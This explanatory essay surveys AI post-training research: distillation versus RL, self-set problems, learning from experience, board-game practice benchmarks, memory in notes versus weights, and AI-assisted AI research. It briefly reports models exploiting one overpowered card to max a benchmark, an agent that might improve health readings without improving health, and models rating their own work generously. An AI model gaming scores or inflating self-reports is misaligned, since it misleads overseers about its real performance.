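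On-policy distillation can take much less compute than RL. Alibaba's "Qwen3 Technical Report" (2025) compares the two on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to imitate stronger models and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours, about 15 times as many points per GPU-hour. It also improved the model's pass@64, which RL did not.

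Those 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher, which had itself gone through RL. Distillation reduces the compute needed to pass on a skill that some model already has, so it helps a company that wants many small models much more than one trying to improve its best model.

RL can also keep improving a student model after distillation from a teacher stops helping. In *OPDSearch+*, Wang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a live search engine. Distillation from an ordinary chat model without special search training tended to be unstable and to limit the student to its teacher's level. When RL followed distillation, the student beat earlier RL-trained models of its size on seven benchmarks, by 13.1% on one of them. Wang concludes that RL alone could not have achieved this result. That is a strong claim given that only one model size was tested, but it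 fits the earlier finding that RL works better from a better starting point.

A company without a stronger teacher can try self-distillation, which uses the same model as the teacher but gives it extra information, such as the correct answer or the error message that the attempt produced. The teacher may then be able to identify where the attempt went wrong, even though it couldn't have avoided the mistake without that information. The method still needs outside information and a model that can interpret it.

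### Problems the model sets itself

In RL, a model learns most from problems it solves about half the time, and fewer of these remain as it improves. The curriculum experiments selected such problems from an existing set, but a model could instead write new ones.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with two copies of one base model. A challenger writes a mathematics problem and a solver attempts it several times. Nobody has supplied an answer, so the program treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If a share *p* of the attempts give that answer, the challenger's reward is

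1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|

The challenger's reward is 1 when half of the solver's attempts agree, 0.2 when 90% agree and 0 when all agree, so it learns to write problems at the edge of the solver's ability. The solver then trains on the problems of medium difficulty, and the cycle repeats with both improved copies. This raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on mathematics tests by 6.5 points without any human-written problems.

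The method's weakness is that it treats the majority answer as correct. As the problems got harder, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. When five attempts out of eight agree on a wrong answer, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +0.77, while any correct attempts among the other three get −1.29, so the model becomes more likely to repeat the mistake. More rounds of training would make this worse unless an outside source corrected the answers.

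*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by having the model write short programs and predict what they do. Running each program shows whether the prediction was right. But this limits the method to tasks a program can check, so premise 4 applies again.

Some researchers want to see whether an agent can choose its own goals without any reward. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) lets agents explore one game from each of five series with no time limit, demonstrations, instructions or scores. It then tests them on tasks in that game and in an unplayed game from the same series. The project's own method treats curiosity as a search for interesting moments of play that an agent might learn from. This approach is closer to how people learn a new game, but the tests cover short tasks, so success would not show that an agent could set itself useful long-term goals.

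### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton argue that imitating people can't take AI much beyond what people already know, and that the supply of high-quality human data is running out. They propose that agents instead learn from a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years. Rewards would come from measurable effects in the world, rather than from a person or model judging an answer before anyone has acted on it, as often happens today.

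In one of Silver and Sutton's examples, a health agent tracks a user's sleep, heart rate and activity over many months and learns which advice helps. The user states the goal, and the system learns how to combine the measurements into a reward that matches it. This is RL with a different source of tasks and rewards. They treat AlphaProof as an early sign of the change, since it started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more through practice.

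Their proposal would extend RL to work that no program can check immediately, but the results would arrive slowly. If advice takes a month to show an effect, each user provides 12 results a year. The small RL run by Cheng and colleagues used 1.64 million attempts, and collecting that many results in a year would take about 137,000 users. A large AI company has far more users, but each result would depend on many things besides the advice, so the signal would be much noisier than the signal from checking a mathematics answer. An agent could also learn to improve the readings without improving anyone's health.

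*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* takes up Silver and Sutton's emphasis on experience in a much narrower way. Most RL runs start from the base model and discard what earlier runs learned. This method keeps a model from an earlier run as an adviser. As the new model writes, the program calculates

discrepancy = ln(new model's probability) − ln(adviser's probability)

for each token. If the new model gives a token a 60% chance and the adviser gives it 1%, the discrepancy is ln 60, or about 4.1. When it exceeds a threshold, the program discards the token and lets the adviser choose another. Only one attempt in each group of 16 gets this help, only during the first 60 training steps, and training uses that attempt only if its answer is correct.

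The method beat ordinary RLVR with two Qwen base models and needed fewer steps. But the adviser came from a complete RL run on the same base model, so the approach saves compute only if a developer has already done such a run. It also stores experience from training, whereas Patel objected that models stop learning once they are deployed.

### Practice at a board game

Epoch AI designed EBR-bench to test whether models improve with practice. The models repeatedly play the opening section of Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game, and can score up to 21 objectives each time. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

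Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that models' scores stayed flat over as many as 30 playthroughs. Epoch AI had told the models that only the last fifth would count and encouraged them to take notes, but they still made the same mistakes. The main danger in the game is fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and shortens the day. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue a round and gets about 15 rounds, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points a round and got fewer than eight rounds. The models also tried few of the possible decks, although the best deck might score twice as much as the worst.

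A strategy guide from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. The models also made limited use of good advice, so poor note-taking couldn't explain the whole failure. A later guide with step-by-step instructions had a larger effect.

The result held for only a few months, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. To separate learning from general skill, Epoch AI now takes the best score from the last two playthroughs in a run of ten and subtracts the best score from a run of only two. In July this learning score was close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

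The comparison with people is rough. The 13 people who completed the experiment had no separate two-game run, so Epoch AI measured how much they improved after their first two games. They knew those games would not count and may have tried less hard, which would make their learning look greater than it was. If so, the gap between the models and people is even smaller than measured.

A model can also score high on the game without learning broadly. Epoch AI's staff page *Benjamin Ou* reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card because it let players skip much of the strategy the benchmark was supposed to test, and now runs new models without it.

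A second test supports the same conclusion. ARC-AGI-3 counts how many actions a model takes to solve an unfamiliar puzzle, which indicates how much experience it needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on the levels it completed. This doesn't show how efficiently the model would have learned the others.

### Notes and weights

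None of this learning changed the models' parameters, or weights. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window fills up, the software replaces the older text with a summary. In EBR-bench, only the summaries and the model's own notes carry lessons from one game to the next. An outside audit in July found that models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions uncorrected. Epoch AI declined to make the models reorganise their notes, because it considers doing so unprompted part of the skill.

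Developers have been improving this kind of memory. OpenAI's coding tool now lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes across context windows and search older windows for details it didn't write down. An agent could use notes like these to remember why an earlier fix failed, which would address Yao's complaint that agents don't become familiar with a company's code.

People can read and correct notes, and a bad note in one office does not affect other customers. But the model has to find and reread them each time, and some skills are hard to put into words, such as a chess player's ability to see at a glance that a position is dangerous.

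Updating a model's weights could store such skills, but it can also damage skills the model already has. Lu trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model as a company's internal assistant. After training on a mixture that included company documents, the model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. Lu then used the original model as the teacher in on-policy distillation. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the document score rose to 41%. This was a single planned round of training, and a model that learned from its work every day would have to avoid such damage hundreds of times.

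Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, still described continual learning as one of the big unsolved problems after GPT-5.5 came out, according to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. That is still a fair description of learning in the weights. But for many jobs, an employer may not care whether a model stores what it learns in its weights or in notes. If notes let a model learn a company's procedures, Patel's objection is much weaker. An ordinary job is very different from a board game with ten attempts and a definite score, though, because the employee may never learn which decision was the mistake.

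### AI that improves training methods

Pretraining has already improved, which Kaplan attributes mainly to better algorithms. AI systems could speed up the search for further algorithmic improvements. If they did, progress might not slow much even if it required new methods.

The companies give different accounts of how far this has gone. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed one new model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. The following month, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*,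 the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

Both statements can be true. AI can contribute a lot to each new model while progress stays at the same speed, if each gain is harder to find than the last. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) suggests that companies may need better AI just to maintain their pace. The statements would conflict only if Kavukcuoglu meant that progress had sped up since DeepMind measured it.

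Anthropic gave a higher estimate in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Claude models, and Epoch AI found that models tend to rate their own work generously.

Even at face value, 26% implies a modest speed-up. If a project needs 100 days of work, done in order, and AI does 26 of them instantly, the project takes 74 days and finishes 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger if Claude also ran experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for, or smaller if people spent many of the saved days checking its work. The growth from 1% to 26% in six months matters more than the level, because the same calculation gives a twofold speed-up at 50% and a tenfold one at 90%.

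The work that AI leads may also be the easier part. Anthropic's agents did well on a research problem for which people had written the scoring rules. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested agents without such rules. It gave them the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of compute, and the unpublished paper's authors graded the results. For both papers tested, the agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the question. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most evaluations miss this weakness because they use narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

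Two papers are a small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may undervalue a different approach to it. But Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also answers no, based on early evidence from another evaluation, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. Kinniment and colleagues find that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly, so the answer could change quickly.

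Naam estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. In a simple version of such a loop, each gain in capability leads to a further gain equal to a fraction *r* of it. The total is then

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

times the original gain, as long as *r* is below 1. If *r* has to rise 5- to 10-fold to reach 1, it is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and a 10-point gain from other sources eventually becomes 11 to 12.5 points. The loop then helps without running away. Naam stresses that better data are needed and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and the value of *r* could itself rise as models take on more research.

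### What would count as a new method

AI companies change their training methods all the time, so the bottleneck argument needs a test of which changes count as new. People use the word "paradigm" too loosely for it to provide one. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the growing role of learning while a model is in use as part of a paradigm shift. Dubois, describing much the same period from inside OpenAI, considers progress fairly continuous. In his account, users felt a sudden change around December 2025 because the models had become reliable enough to trust with real work. OpenAI had also applied RL algorithms built for checkable problems to messier tasks, which seems more like an extension of existing methods than a replacement for them.

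A better test is to compare a method with the existing recipe at several levels of compute. The table shows invented scores for an existing recipe and two possible improvements.

| Compute | Existing recipe | Method with a tenfold saving | Method with a steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 45 | 40 |
| 10 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 50 | 55 | 60 |

A method that always needs a tenth of the compute is a steady improvement, because a company could get the same result by using ten times as much compute with the old recipe. A method whose performance rises more steeply with compute has no advantage at first, but at 10 units of compute it matches the old recipe at 100, and at 100 units it matches the old recipe at 10,000. A growing advantage like this, or a score that the old recipe never approaches, is a reasonable sign of a new paradigm.

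To count as a new paradigm, a method should change the trend among the strongest models as well as show a steeper slope in an experiment. The ScaleRL recipe has a steeper slope than GRPO, but few people would call it a new paradigm. Reasoning models do meet the condition on the trend. Their lead over models without reasoning on Epoch AI's index has widened by about 8 points a year since September 2024, though some of that may be because companies have put less effort into models that don't reason.

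The newer proposals remain unproven. The Qwen team's tenfold saving comes from a single comparison, which can't show whether the advantage is constant or growing. Training on self-generated problems improved small models until the answer keys became less accurate. The gains on EBR-bench are large, but they came with ordinary releases of stronger models, and nobody has traced them to a particular change in training.

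Learning in the weights would be the easiest to recognise. Two copies of a model could start the same job, both keeping notes but only one having its weights trained daily. If the trained copy's lead kept growing for months without loss of its other skills, continual learning would offer something that more use of existing methods does not. If the two stayed level, better notes would be enough for that job, and the ability Patel says is missing would not require a new training method.
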